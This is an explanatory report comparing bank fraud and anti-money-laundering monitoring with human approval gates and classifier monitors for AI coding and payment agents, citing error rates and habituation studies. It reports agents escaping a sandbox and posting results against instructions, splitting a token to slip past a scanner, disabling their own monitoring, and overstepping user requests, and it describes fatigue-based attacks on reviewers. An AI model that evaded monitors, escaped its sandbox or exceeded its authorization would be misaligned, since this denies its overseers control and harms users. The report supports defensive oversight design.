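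The bank could also vary the cutoff at random. In the earlier example, it could replace the fixed $9,000 limit on monthly cash deposits with a new cutoff between $7,000 and $9,000 for each customer every month. Someone who deposits $8,000 a month would then have a 50% chance of an alert each month, and a one in 4,096 chance of avoiding one for a whole year.

If the totals are spread evenly, this adds 5,000 alerts a year, or $250,000 at $50 each. Lowering the cutoff to $7,000 would cost twice as much. But a launderer who stays under $7,000 still avoids an alert, and the bank has to justify treating customers with identical deposits differently.

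### Adding up amounts over time

Adding up deposits over several weeks catches someone who splits a large deposit into small ones, and similar totals might catch an AI agent that divides an action into steps. The card-fraud model that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe takes past spending into account but scores each payment separately, so several moderately suspicious payments on one card may never raise an alert. If five payments each have an independent 2% chance of being fraudulent, the chance that at least one is fraudulent is almost 10%. The researchers suggest adding a rule for such cards or giving the model the card's recent scores as input.

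Adding up a customer's payments over time has drawbacks too. Calculating the totals can take a lot of computing, so firms often do it in advance and may miss the latest payments. A longer period catches customers who split payments more slowly, but it also flags more ordinary customers with seasonal income. A bank can total only the accounts it can see, so a launderer who deposits $8,000 a month at each of five banks can move $40,000 a month without reaching a $9,000 monthly limit at any of them.

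### Random checks

Only random checks give every event a known chance of review, however low its score. The bank can use them to estimate what its system misses, and criminals can't avoid them by learning a cutoff.

Random checks are a very inefficient way to find new cases of card fraud. Suppose the team in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' test used five of its 100 daily checks on random payments. At a fraud rate of 0.24%, it would find about four frauds a year, and it would miss about 675 fraudulent cards if the five checks it gave up were as productive as the average. Customer disputes reveal far more frauds and use none of the team's checks, but they come too late to prevent the first losses.

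Random checks are more useful in money-laundering monitoring, where no customer will report a missed case. Suppose a bank with 500,000 customers files 300 suspicious activity reports a year. It reviews 1,000 randomly chosen customers who raised no alert and finds three who should have been reported. That suggests about 1,500 missed customers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 300 to 4,400. Even the lower end would mean that the bank misses about as many reportable customers as it finds. At $50 each, the reviews would cost $50,000, though reviewing a whole account without an alert as a starting point would probably take longer than an ordinary review.

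## How are AI agents' actions sent for human approval today?

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are AI agents that write software by editing files and running commands on a user's computer. A busy user can face hundreds of permission requests in a day. Both companies first relied on the user to answer these requests, and now offer a second AI model that reviews actions in the user's place.

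### One command at each gate

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches." A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. The agent lists the branches on a server that the user's colleagues share, picks the ones whose names match a pattern and proposes a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this case from the company's log of internal incidents.

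Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that in manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and shows the user the command. If the command would delete colleagues' work, the user has to notice that from the command itself.

Users can reduce the number of questions by writing rules for types of action. An allow rule lets matching commands run, an ask rule requires approval first, and a deny rule blocks them in every mode. A deny rule for deleting shared branches would stop this command, while a broad allow rule would let it run without approval. Claude Code also has a mode that refuses everything it would otherwise ask about, which is meant for automated jobs where nobody can answer.

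According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs its agent in a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces. The sandbox typically confines the agent to the current project and turns off network access. The agent can work freely inside the sandbox, but it has to ask before deleting branches on a server, because that requires the network. The user can approve the action once or, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, approve that type of action for the whole session.

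In Claude Code's auto mode, the user's rules apply first. Most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder then run without review, and nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flagged. The classifier should block the branch deletion because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

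OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how Codex uses a second agent to judge only the first agent's requests to leave the sandbox. If the second agent refuses three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50, Codex stops the first agent's current turn.

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations and command results from its classifier so that neither a persuasive excuse nor a hostile web page can influence it. But this also means the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer sees command results and the agent's messages to the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning.

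Companies also have to choose what happens when the reviewing model returns no verdict, much as a bank must decide what to do with a held payment when time runs out. Claude Code blocks the action if the server that checks it returns no verdict. The coding agent from the data company Snowflake has a similar gate but shows the user an ordinary prompt instead, according to *Permission modes*.

A person can also approve a whole plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, cites Devin, a coding agent that requests approval once for the plan and again for the finished code.

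### An agent that can spend money

There is much less public evidence on agents that can make payments. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three gates on a simulated personal assistant. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised the same 18 actions during a day that included a trip to the airport. The user's instructions required 11 of the actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the instructions.

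One group had to approve every action, and 11 of its 34 members approved the lounge pass. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions by itself and sent ten to the participant for approval, including all seven that nobody had requested. In that group, 17 of 44 people approved the lounge pass.

The third group set its own rules before the day began, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. For spending, 31 of 35 people chose "ask." When the assistant asked about the lounge pass, 19 of those 31 approved it.

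| Unrequested action | Approved when people saw every action | Approved when a model chose what to show | Approved under people's own "ask" rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

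Including automatic decisions, the three gates blocked 60%, 54% and 40% of the unrequested actions. People who wrote their own rules were the least protected, mostly because they approved the actions when asked. The study can't show why. Yan added participants to the third group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them.

Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake, since someone may be glad of the insurance. Better evidence of inconsistency comes from 56 cases where people had to decide during the day on an action they had said beforehand the assistant should never take, and approved it in 24. The money wasn't real, though, and the group that saw all 18 actions spent only about eight seconds on each.

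None of these gates depended on the amount. A $20 spending limit would have let the insurance through and stopped the lounge pass, although the user had asked for neither. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked both, and also the airport ride the user had asked for. Yan suggests narrower rules based on the recipient, amount or purpose, but didn't test them.

### What a 97% approval rate means

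Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company earlier reported a figure of 93%. It believes such a high rate means many people approve prompts by reflex.

People who approve 97% of prompts may not be checking them, but careful reviewers would also approve 97% if that share of the requests were harmless. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 prompts concern dangerous actions. A perfect reviewer would refuse those ten and approve the other 99.9%. A reviewer who refused 3% at random would approve 97% and probably stop at most one of the ten. In either case, a 97% approval rate means that the prompts rarely change what happens, because the agent does what it proposed after 97 of every 100 interruptions.

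Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. People clearly reject proposals when they have something substantial to judge. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure how closely users watch for danger.

The 97% excludes actions for which users have turned off Claude Code's approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all prompts. About 62% of users have used that mode or turned off prompts for a shell command.

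People give agents more control as they gain experience. Anthropic studied this in February 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. jc-aiwiki's notes on the study, *Measuring agent autonomy*, put the share above 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Many seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

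Anthropic, in text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), attributes part of the rise to people changing a default setting that required approval for every action. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it before their 750th session. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners said that how closely they monitor an agent depends on risk and trust, but also on time and fatigue.

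Approval also rises with experience when people review finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who repeatedly checked code written by agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become less careful, but the code may also have improved.

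*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or ineffective user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even an attentive user could have approved it. Because the reports cover only accidents, they don't show how often either practice leads to damage.

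### How often automatic reviewers are wrong

An automatic reviewer can block harmless actions or miss dangerous ones, and developers usually measure the two errors on different data. Anthropic measured wrongful blocks on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company.

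OpenAI's tests, reported in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), used artificial examples of agents overstepping their instructions and of agents following hostile instructions planted in material they had read.

The table's last column assumes that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. That figure is an illustration, because neither company has published the actual share.

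| Reviewer and test | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed | Errors per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, real actions | 0.4% | 17% | 40 wrong blocks, 1.7 misses |
| Auto mode, artificial data leaks | not tested | 5.7% | 0.6 misses |
| Auto mode, ambiguous tasks | 19.8% | 81% | 1,980 wrong blocks, 8.1 misses |
| Auto-review, artificial overstepping | not tested | 9.7% | 1.0 misses |
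| Auto-review, artificial hostile instructions | not tested | 0.7% | 0.1 misses |

Using the figures in the first row, auto mode would block about 48 actions, and eight of them would be dangerous, which is a precision of 17%. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, precision would fall to 2%. A wrong block is less of a burden than a false alert at a bank, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task and nobody has to investigate.

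The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, just as a bank's fraud records leave out undetected fraud. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

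The third row comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel an old computing job from a list that also includes similar jobs belonging to other people. Of the 253 actions, 142 affected something the user had not authorized, and auto mode stopped 27 of them. The 81% it missed includes actions that auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

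Ji and colleagues stress that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because ordinary work contains far fewer borderline cases. But their result does show that a company can't assume a published error rate will hold for its own tasks. The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and Anthropic's changes then cut the miss rate on such attacks from 12% to 7%.

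OpenAI also published an illustration of how much work its gate saves, based on its internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and run without review. In manual mode, the other 720 would each interrupt a person. Auto-review approves 713 of them and refuses seven. The agent finds a safer alternative for four of the seven, so three reach the user.

Most of the reduction from 10,000 actions to 720 reviews therefore comes from the sandbox, and Auto-review's error rates don't cover actions inside it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a request look harmless, and they report that testers misled the reviewer.

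### Testing the people

Anthropic planted test cases to find out whether people notice dangerous commands. It had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

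The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed six that the testers had refused.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like an effect of the fatigue and habit described earlier, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands testers refused, so we can't tell whether they paid less attention or became more willing to approve.

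The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a developer guarding a company's live database might do much better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that auto mode works, since people use the agent more when it interrupts them less. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model graded the harm, and the sample leaves out harmful sessions that the safety system missed.

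People judge an agent's requests better when the approval prompt includes more information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. In one example, the agent asks to send a file to an auditor whom the user has approved. The user had said to send only totals, but the agent built the file from the full invoice records. The request itself looks fine, so to catch the problem a reviewer has to know what the agent did several steps earlier.

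Each volunteer used one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

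The volunteers became more discerning as well as more suspicious. Their d′, a measure of ability from signal detection theory, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the last version. Most of the gain came from having more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be chance, since only 20 users saw each prompt.

Better prompts also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 10,000 prompts would take about 92 hours, compared with 45 hours for the short version. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, and people would probably miss a larger share of unsafe requests in ordinary use, where they are rare.

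People can also miss defects when they review the finished work instead of each action. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed defects that made a test fail. When the tests passed, they often missed the defect and were still highly confident in the result. Some had run only generic checks, and others had seen evidence of the problem but misread it.

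## Where does the comparison between payments and agent actions hold, and where does it fail?

Suppose a company builds its approval gate the way a bank builds a fraud filter. Its agents propose 10,000 actions a day, and five of those actions would do harm. A classifier scores each action and sends those above a cutoff to a person. It flags four of the five harmful actions and 2% of the other 9,995. These figures are illustrative.

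Reviewers would receive about 204 prompts a day. At two minutes each, these would take about seven hours to review, compared with 333 hours to review everything. About one prompt in 50 would concern a harmful action.

False alarms about agent actions grow with volume, as they do for payments. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a 1% false-positive rate produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 42 people a full working day.

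*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) extends the calculation to a year's losses:

expected loss = N × q × (1 − d) × l,

where N is the number of actions, q the share that are unsafe, d the share of unsafe actions stopped before they run, and l the loss from each one that gets through. In the example, 365 harmful actions a year would escape, and at $1,000 each they would cost $365,000. In the paper's own example, a small pilot needed no containment. At the proposed full volume, the company had to stop about 75% of unsafe actions, and reviewing a sample would have stopped about 31%.

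A company can use this formula only if it knows the loss, the share of actions that are unsafe, and how many of those its gate stops. Card-fraud teams can estimate all three, but other bank teams often can't.

| | Card fraud | Money laundering | Sanctions screening | Agent changes to code and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss | Roughly the amount | No agreed price | A penalty, often reduced | From almost nothing to no agreed price |
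| When the truth emerges | Within weeks, if the customer notices | Often never | Often during review | From seconds to never |
| Confirmed past cases | Many | Few | Few, but testers can alter listed names | Few, and soon out of date |
| What the reviewer judges | A payment | Weeks of activity | Whether two names belong to one party | A command and the steps before it |
| Can a mistake be undone? | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Often, if a copy exists |
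| Cost of waiting | A lost sale | Usually little | A delayed payment | Often little |

### Harm without an amount

A fraudulent $5,000 payment costs somebody about $5,000, but the harm from deleting a database depends on whether the company has a recent copy. Restoring the database may take a few minutes if it does, while having no copy may put the company out of business, and the delete command can look the same in both cases.

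Anthropic rated harm in real Claude Code sessions on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of in money. Zero meant a fully reversible change on the user's own machine, such as overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a live database rated 7, and leaking a company's entire source code rated 10. The scale ranks harms but doesn't show how many 7s are as bad as one 10, so multiplying a rating by a probability doesn't give an expected loss.

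A company can choose a penalty for each kind of mistake, but that choice may then determine the cutoff. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) set penalties for mishandling 125 hand-labeled agent actions. The penalty was 1 for sending a safe action to a person, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that should have been blocked. Under these values, sending almost everything to a person gave the lowest total penalty.

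Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would change the result. The mix of actions also matters, because 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous, compared with five in 10,000 in the example above. If every action is either safe or should be blocked, Turan's costs justify review when the chance that an action should be blocked is above 2%. Few ordinary actions would reach that level. If the company raised the cost of a miss from 50 to 5,000, the cutoff would fall to 0.02%, and even an average action in the example would justify review.

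Anti-money-laundering teams also struggle to put a price on a missed case, but they can calculate how much it would cost to catch one more, and the same method works for agent actions. If review takes two minutes per action and costs $1 a minute, checking the 9,796 actions that the classifier didn't flag would cost about $19,600 a day and find one more harmful action. A company that leaves them unchecked is choosing not to spend $19,600 to prevent that action. Managers can discuss whether that choice is reasonable even if they can't agree on the price of a leaked file.

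### Too few confirmed cases

The card data that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used contained about 130,000 frauds from ten months. Anthropic had only 52 real cases of overstepping for its tests, because each case requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label the attempt.

Those 52 cases also cover only overeagerness, one of four reasons Anthropic lists for why an agent might take a dangerous action. An agent may also misunderstand what the action will affect, be hijacked by hostile instructions, or pursue a goal of its own. The miss rate on the 52 cases may not hold for these other three, just as it did not hold in Ji and colleagues' test.

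Past cases also go out of date when the model changes. Criminals change their methods too, but not all at once on the day a bank installs new software. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted results to a public website despite instructions to share them only on the company's internal chat. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this kind of behavior.

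Deng's method for automating fraud decisions counts an audited payment as evidence only after enough time has passed to learn whether it was fraudulent. If a company applied the same rule to approving agent actions, harm took a month to appear, and the company changed models every two months, it would have no usable evidence about its current model half the time.

Random checks of unflagged actions would help, but slowly. Reviewing 300 a day would take ten hours, longer than the 204 prompts take, and would catch the one harmful action among the 9,796 unflagged each day only about once a month.

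Reports from staff are quicker but don't solve the selective-labels problem. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every session record that employees had independently flagged. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, objects that this result reveals little if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. It recommends that companies publish how many artificial attacks their monitors send to reviewers, how many of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes.

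### Harm spread over many steps

In another case from OpenAI's long-running model, a scanner blocked a command because it contained a login token. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner did not detect it. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to a result nobody would approve.

A bank can catch split cash deposits by adding them up, but the two halves of a token have no amounts to add, so a monitor has to work out what they do together. Anthropic's classifier does this for simple cases. It treats a chain of linked commands as one action, and if the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the program.

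A company that judges whole sessions needs a separate score for each session, because stopping every session that contains a flagged action would stop most harmless ones. Suppose the 10,000 actions come from 100 sessions of 100 actions each. If the classifier flags 2% of harmless actions at random, 87% of harmless sessions will contain at least one flag.

OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole session, pauses it if the work seems to be crossing a boundary, and lets the user continue after a false alarm. But long sessions are hard to score. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found that standard monitors could rate long harmless sessions as more suspicious than malicious ones.

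Agents can also pass work to other agents. The second agent receives the first agent's instructions where a user's request would normally appear, so whatever it does can look authorized. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and checks the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first. A company that runs all the agents can inspect the whole chain, unlike a bank tracing money through accounts at other banks.

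### The same mistake in thousands of places

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes an earlier paper that identifies "scalability and replicability" as the main difference between machine and human agents. Copies of one model can repeat the same mistake wherever people use it.

Suppose 10,000 users each have an agent with a one in 10,000 chance of taking a harmful action on any given day. If the chances are independent, the company should expect about one harmful action a day and would almost never see ten. But an update might make the model misread a common instruction for every user at once. The company could then see no harm for 27 years, followed by 10,000 cases in one day. The long-run average is the same, but a review team sized for one case a day could not handle 10,000 at once.

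Fraud comes in waves, for instance after thieves steal a shop's card records, but banks use different filters, so a payment that passes at one bank may fail at another. Anthropic has made a single classifier the default for many Claude Code users, so a dangerous action that it mistakes for a safe one could pass in all their sessions. But the company can correct the mistake for all of them with one update.

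### How long does a review take?

Two minutes is a reasonable guess for reviewing a simple payment, but bank review times vary widely. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (2025) cites benchmarks of about two hours for an average suspicious activity report case and up to 21 hours for a complex one. If a reviewer needed 15 minutes to understand each proposed change to a program, the 204 prompts would take 51 hours instead of seven. The company could copy banks by having a first reviewer close the simple cases and a specialist examine the rest.

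Even seven hours of review may be too much for one person. Turan's simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for a set number of reviews. After that, the chance of a correct decision falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. If that decline began after 50 reviews, one reviewer handling all 204 prompts would stop only about two of the four harmful actions, while four reviewers with 51 prompts each would stop nearly all of them. Turan assumed this decline rather than measuring it in people, and even fresh reviewers probably make some mistakes.

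In Turan's own simulation, with the same 50-review limit, sending every action to the reviewer let 39% of dangerous actions through. The best policy sent 72% of all actions to the reviewer and let 22% of the dangerous ones through. An attacker could exploit the decline by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. With a limit of 25 reviews and a gate that sent most routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. When the gate sent only about a quarter of routine actions, the attack failed until there had been roughly 100 of them.

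Unlike a card payment, an agent may also interfere with the gate that reviews its actions. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened some of the systems monitoring them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A company therefore can't assume its gate still works as it did when last tested.

### Where agents are easier to control

Many agent actions can be undone, whereas the bank can't reverse the instant payments in *PixSim*. If an agent overwrites a file and restoring it takes five minutes, the loss is about $5, and a $2 review is worthwhile only if the chance of harm exceeds 40%. If the file can't be restored and is worth $50,000, the same review is worthwhile if the chance exceeds 0.004%. Knowing whether a backup exists can therefore matter more than having a better suspicion score.

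*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and sending irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact ones to people. Anthropic applies this idea by letting the agent edit project files without review, because version control keeps the earlier text.

Undoing an action doesn't always undo its effects. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its model had posted publicly, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

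Wrongly blocking an agent's action also costs less than wrongly blocking a payment, because the agent usually tries another way. If a retry costs 10 cents and a human review costs $2, review is never the cheapest choice under the three-way rule for passing, reviewing or blocking a payment, because even a wrong block costs less than a review. This helps explain why Claude Code and Codex return most refusals to the agent instead of asking the user.

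The low cost of a wrong block also justifies a lower cutoff. Anthropic's fast first stage alone wrongly blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of harmful ones. Adding the slower second stage changes these figures to 0.4% and 17%. With 10,000 actions a day, five of them harmful, using only the first stage would cause about 810 more wrong blocks a day than using both, and would stop about one more harmful action every two days. That is roughly 1,560 retries for each extra harmful action stopped, which would cost $156 at 10 cents per retry. If each wrong block cost $20, as in the earlier card example, the total would be about $31,000.

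Using only the first stage would actually cost more than $156. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after 20 blocks in a session. If 8.5% of harmless actions were blocked, that would happen after about 235 of them. Some tasks also have no safe alternative to the blocked action, so the agent can't finish them without approval.

Waiting often does little harm, for the same reason. An agent working on a coding task overnight can leave one risky command for its owner to review and continue with other work, while a shopper at a checkout won't wait until morning. The owner also knows what they asked for, whereas a fraud analyst may have to call the cardholder to find out what they intended.

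A company can reduce the number of actions its agents take when reviewers are busy, but a bank can't ask its customers to make fewer payments because its analysts are busy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when the queue exceeds it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers.

Companies can also rerun an agent's work under controlled conditions. OpenAI rebuilt a small set of the environments in which its long-running model had misbehaved and ran the model again with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. The replay was inexact because the copies were imperfect and the model may act differently on each run. A bank can rescore old payments with a new model, but it can't see what a thief would have done after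 a block.

Agents can also leave a complete log of their commands and explain a decision when asked, but the log is better evidence than the explanation. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an AI agent reviewed a classifier's decisions on 60 payments and did not improve them overall. It often wrote a coherent justification even when it had replaced a correct decision with a wrong one. The researchers then tried a rule that sent a case to a person when the agent contradicted a confident classifier. The rule selected two cases, and the agent was wrong in both, but the researchers had designed the rule after seeing the agent's mistakes.

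### The case for and against the analogy

*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, makes the most direct case for learning from banks. It calls money-laundering monitoring "structurally the closest analogue," ahead of drug safety monitoring and aviation incident reporting. Banks and AI providers both handle huge numbers of small events and can identify the customer behind each one. The paper concludes that cutoffs should be recalibrated regularly, not fixed permanently in law. It also argues that money-laundering controls would be easy to evade without international coordination, which AI monitoring lacks.

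The paper doesn't claim an exact match. Drug regulators run their own reporting systems, so they don't depend entirely on the company that sells the product. In aviation, accidents are investigated separately from deciding who is liable. Either approach might suit AI incidents better than a bank's filing duties.

*Beyond Training* mainly shows that monitoring on this scale is possible, not that it prevents much crime. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* cites Nazzari and Reuter (2025), who found little evidence that heavy spending on compliance has made laundering harder or more expensive. A company that copied a bank's monitoring could end up with a similar number of alerts and know no better than the bank how much harm the monitoring prevents.

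Turan instead separates payments from agent actions by whether the right answer can be established. Turan borrows methods from fraud research, including DeCCaF and FALCON, but says the paper's own approach doesn't apply to bank fraud. A bank usually finds out whether a payment was fraudulent, so it can check the model and the reviewer against the outcome and use whichever predicts better. For agent actions, people may never agree on the right answer. Turan had language models play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one called 87 of 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Overall agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

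The objection applies to card fraud more than to money-laundering monitoring, where investigators also rely on judgment. And some agent actions are clearly right or wrong. If an agent deletes the wrong customer's record, reviewers who notice it will agree it was a mistake, however cautious they are. Three simulated personalities are also weak evidence of how much real colleagues would disagree, since Turan chose them to differ.

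FICO, which sells fraud-detection software, argues in *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* that the comparison is difficult even when an agent makes an ordinary payment, because existing models are built for human payers. Hundreds of purchases within seconds used to be a warning sign, but an authorized agent can make them legitimately. An agent that pays through a direct software connection leaves no typing or swiping patterns to check, and banks have no record of what normal agent behavior looks like.

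FICO sells a product for this problem, but the objection is sound. It concerns the evidence that goes into the score. A bank could keep its rule for comparing expected loss with the cost of review, but it might need new data to estimate the probability of fraud.

The comparison is strongest for problems that don't depend on why an event is harmful: harmful events are rare, reviewers have limited time, and some harmful events fall below the cutoff and are missed. It is weakest when a company uses a bank's actual cutoff or error rate. Card-fraud review has the best formulas for setting a cutoff, but agent developers often lack the numbers to put into them. Anti-money-laundering teams are used to working without those numbers, but they have much less evidence than card-fraud teams that their decisions are right.

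### Which agent actions most resemble banking?

The comparison holds best when the agent's action is itself a payment, because it has an amount and a recipient, and the customer can say whether they authorized it. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) tested a gate that approves, reviews or rejects simulated payments by agents. The gate rejected or sent to review 65% of the fraudulent payments, which accounted for 83% of the money in fraudulent payments. The paper warns against treating that money as losses prevented, since a reviewer might still approve a payment.

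The gate rejected every payment that went beyond the agent's permissions. This check is easier for agents than for human customers, because software can compare an agent's payment with a written permission. But the gate approved 27% of the payments made after an attacker had taken over an agent, perhaps because many of them looked like the agent's usual ones.

An agent can also be tricked into paying, like the victims of authorized push payment fraud. *ScamWorld* (2026) tests agents on fraudulent websites. In cases involving a payment, agents that had noticed something suspicious still went ahead in 328 of 1,433, or 23%. When the site asked for passwords, card details or access to a digital wallet, they went ahead in only 3 of 360. Most of the agents that voiced a concern but were still deceived cited the user's request as their reason, and some treated a spending limit as permission to pay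 unexpected fees. An agent's doubts are therefore a useful reason for a gate to hold a payment, but the agent won't reliably stop on its own.

Refunds are similar to payments, except that the company usually bears the loss and can check the claim against its own sales records. In *How to Add Human Review and Approval Gates to AI Agent Actions*, a guide from the software company Arcjet, refunds above a set amount go to a person for review. If a review costs $2 and would save the full amount of a fraudulent refund, a $50 refund is worth reviewing when the chance of fraud exceeds 4%, and a $1,000 refund when it exceeds 0.2%. Like the $10,000 cash reporting threshold, a limit on each refund can be evaded by splitting a large sum into smaller ones. With a limit of $100, someone who manipulated the agent could collect 20 refunds of $90 without any review unless the gate also checked their total.

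Account changes look less like payments because no money moves at first. Suppose an agent reads a forged email and replaces the bank details of a supplier the company pays $20,000 a month. The company loses $20,000 with each payment until the supplier complains. It has until the first of those payments to call the supplier on a number it already had, which is a longer hold window than a bank usually gets. Under Arcjet's guide, a person reviews every change to payment details, whatever its score.

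Some of a bank's legal duties also apply when an agent makes payments. The firm is still strictly liable if the agent pays someone on a sanctions list. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) rates agents that handle purchases, payments or claims as medium risk and argues that this is the lowest suitable rating for any that serve customers. It bases this partly on the US guidance for bank models, but the current version of that guidance doesn't cover agentic AI. Its other reason, consumer protection, is better because losing money to a wrong payment harms a customer in the same way whether a clerk or an agent made it.
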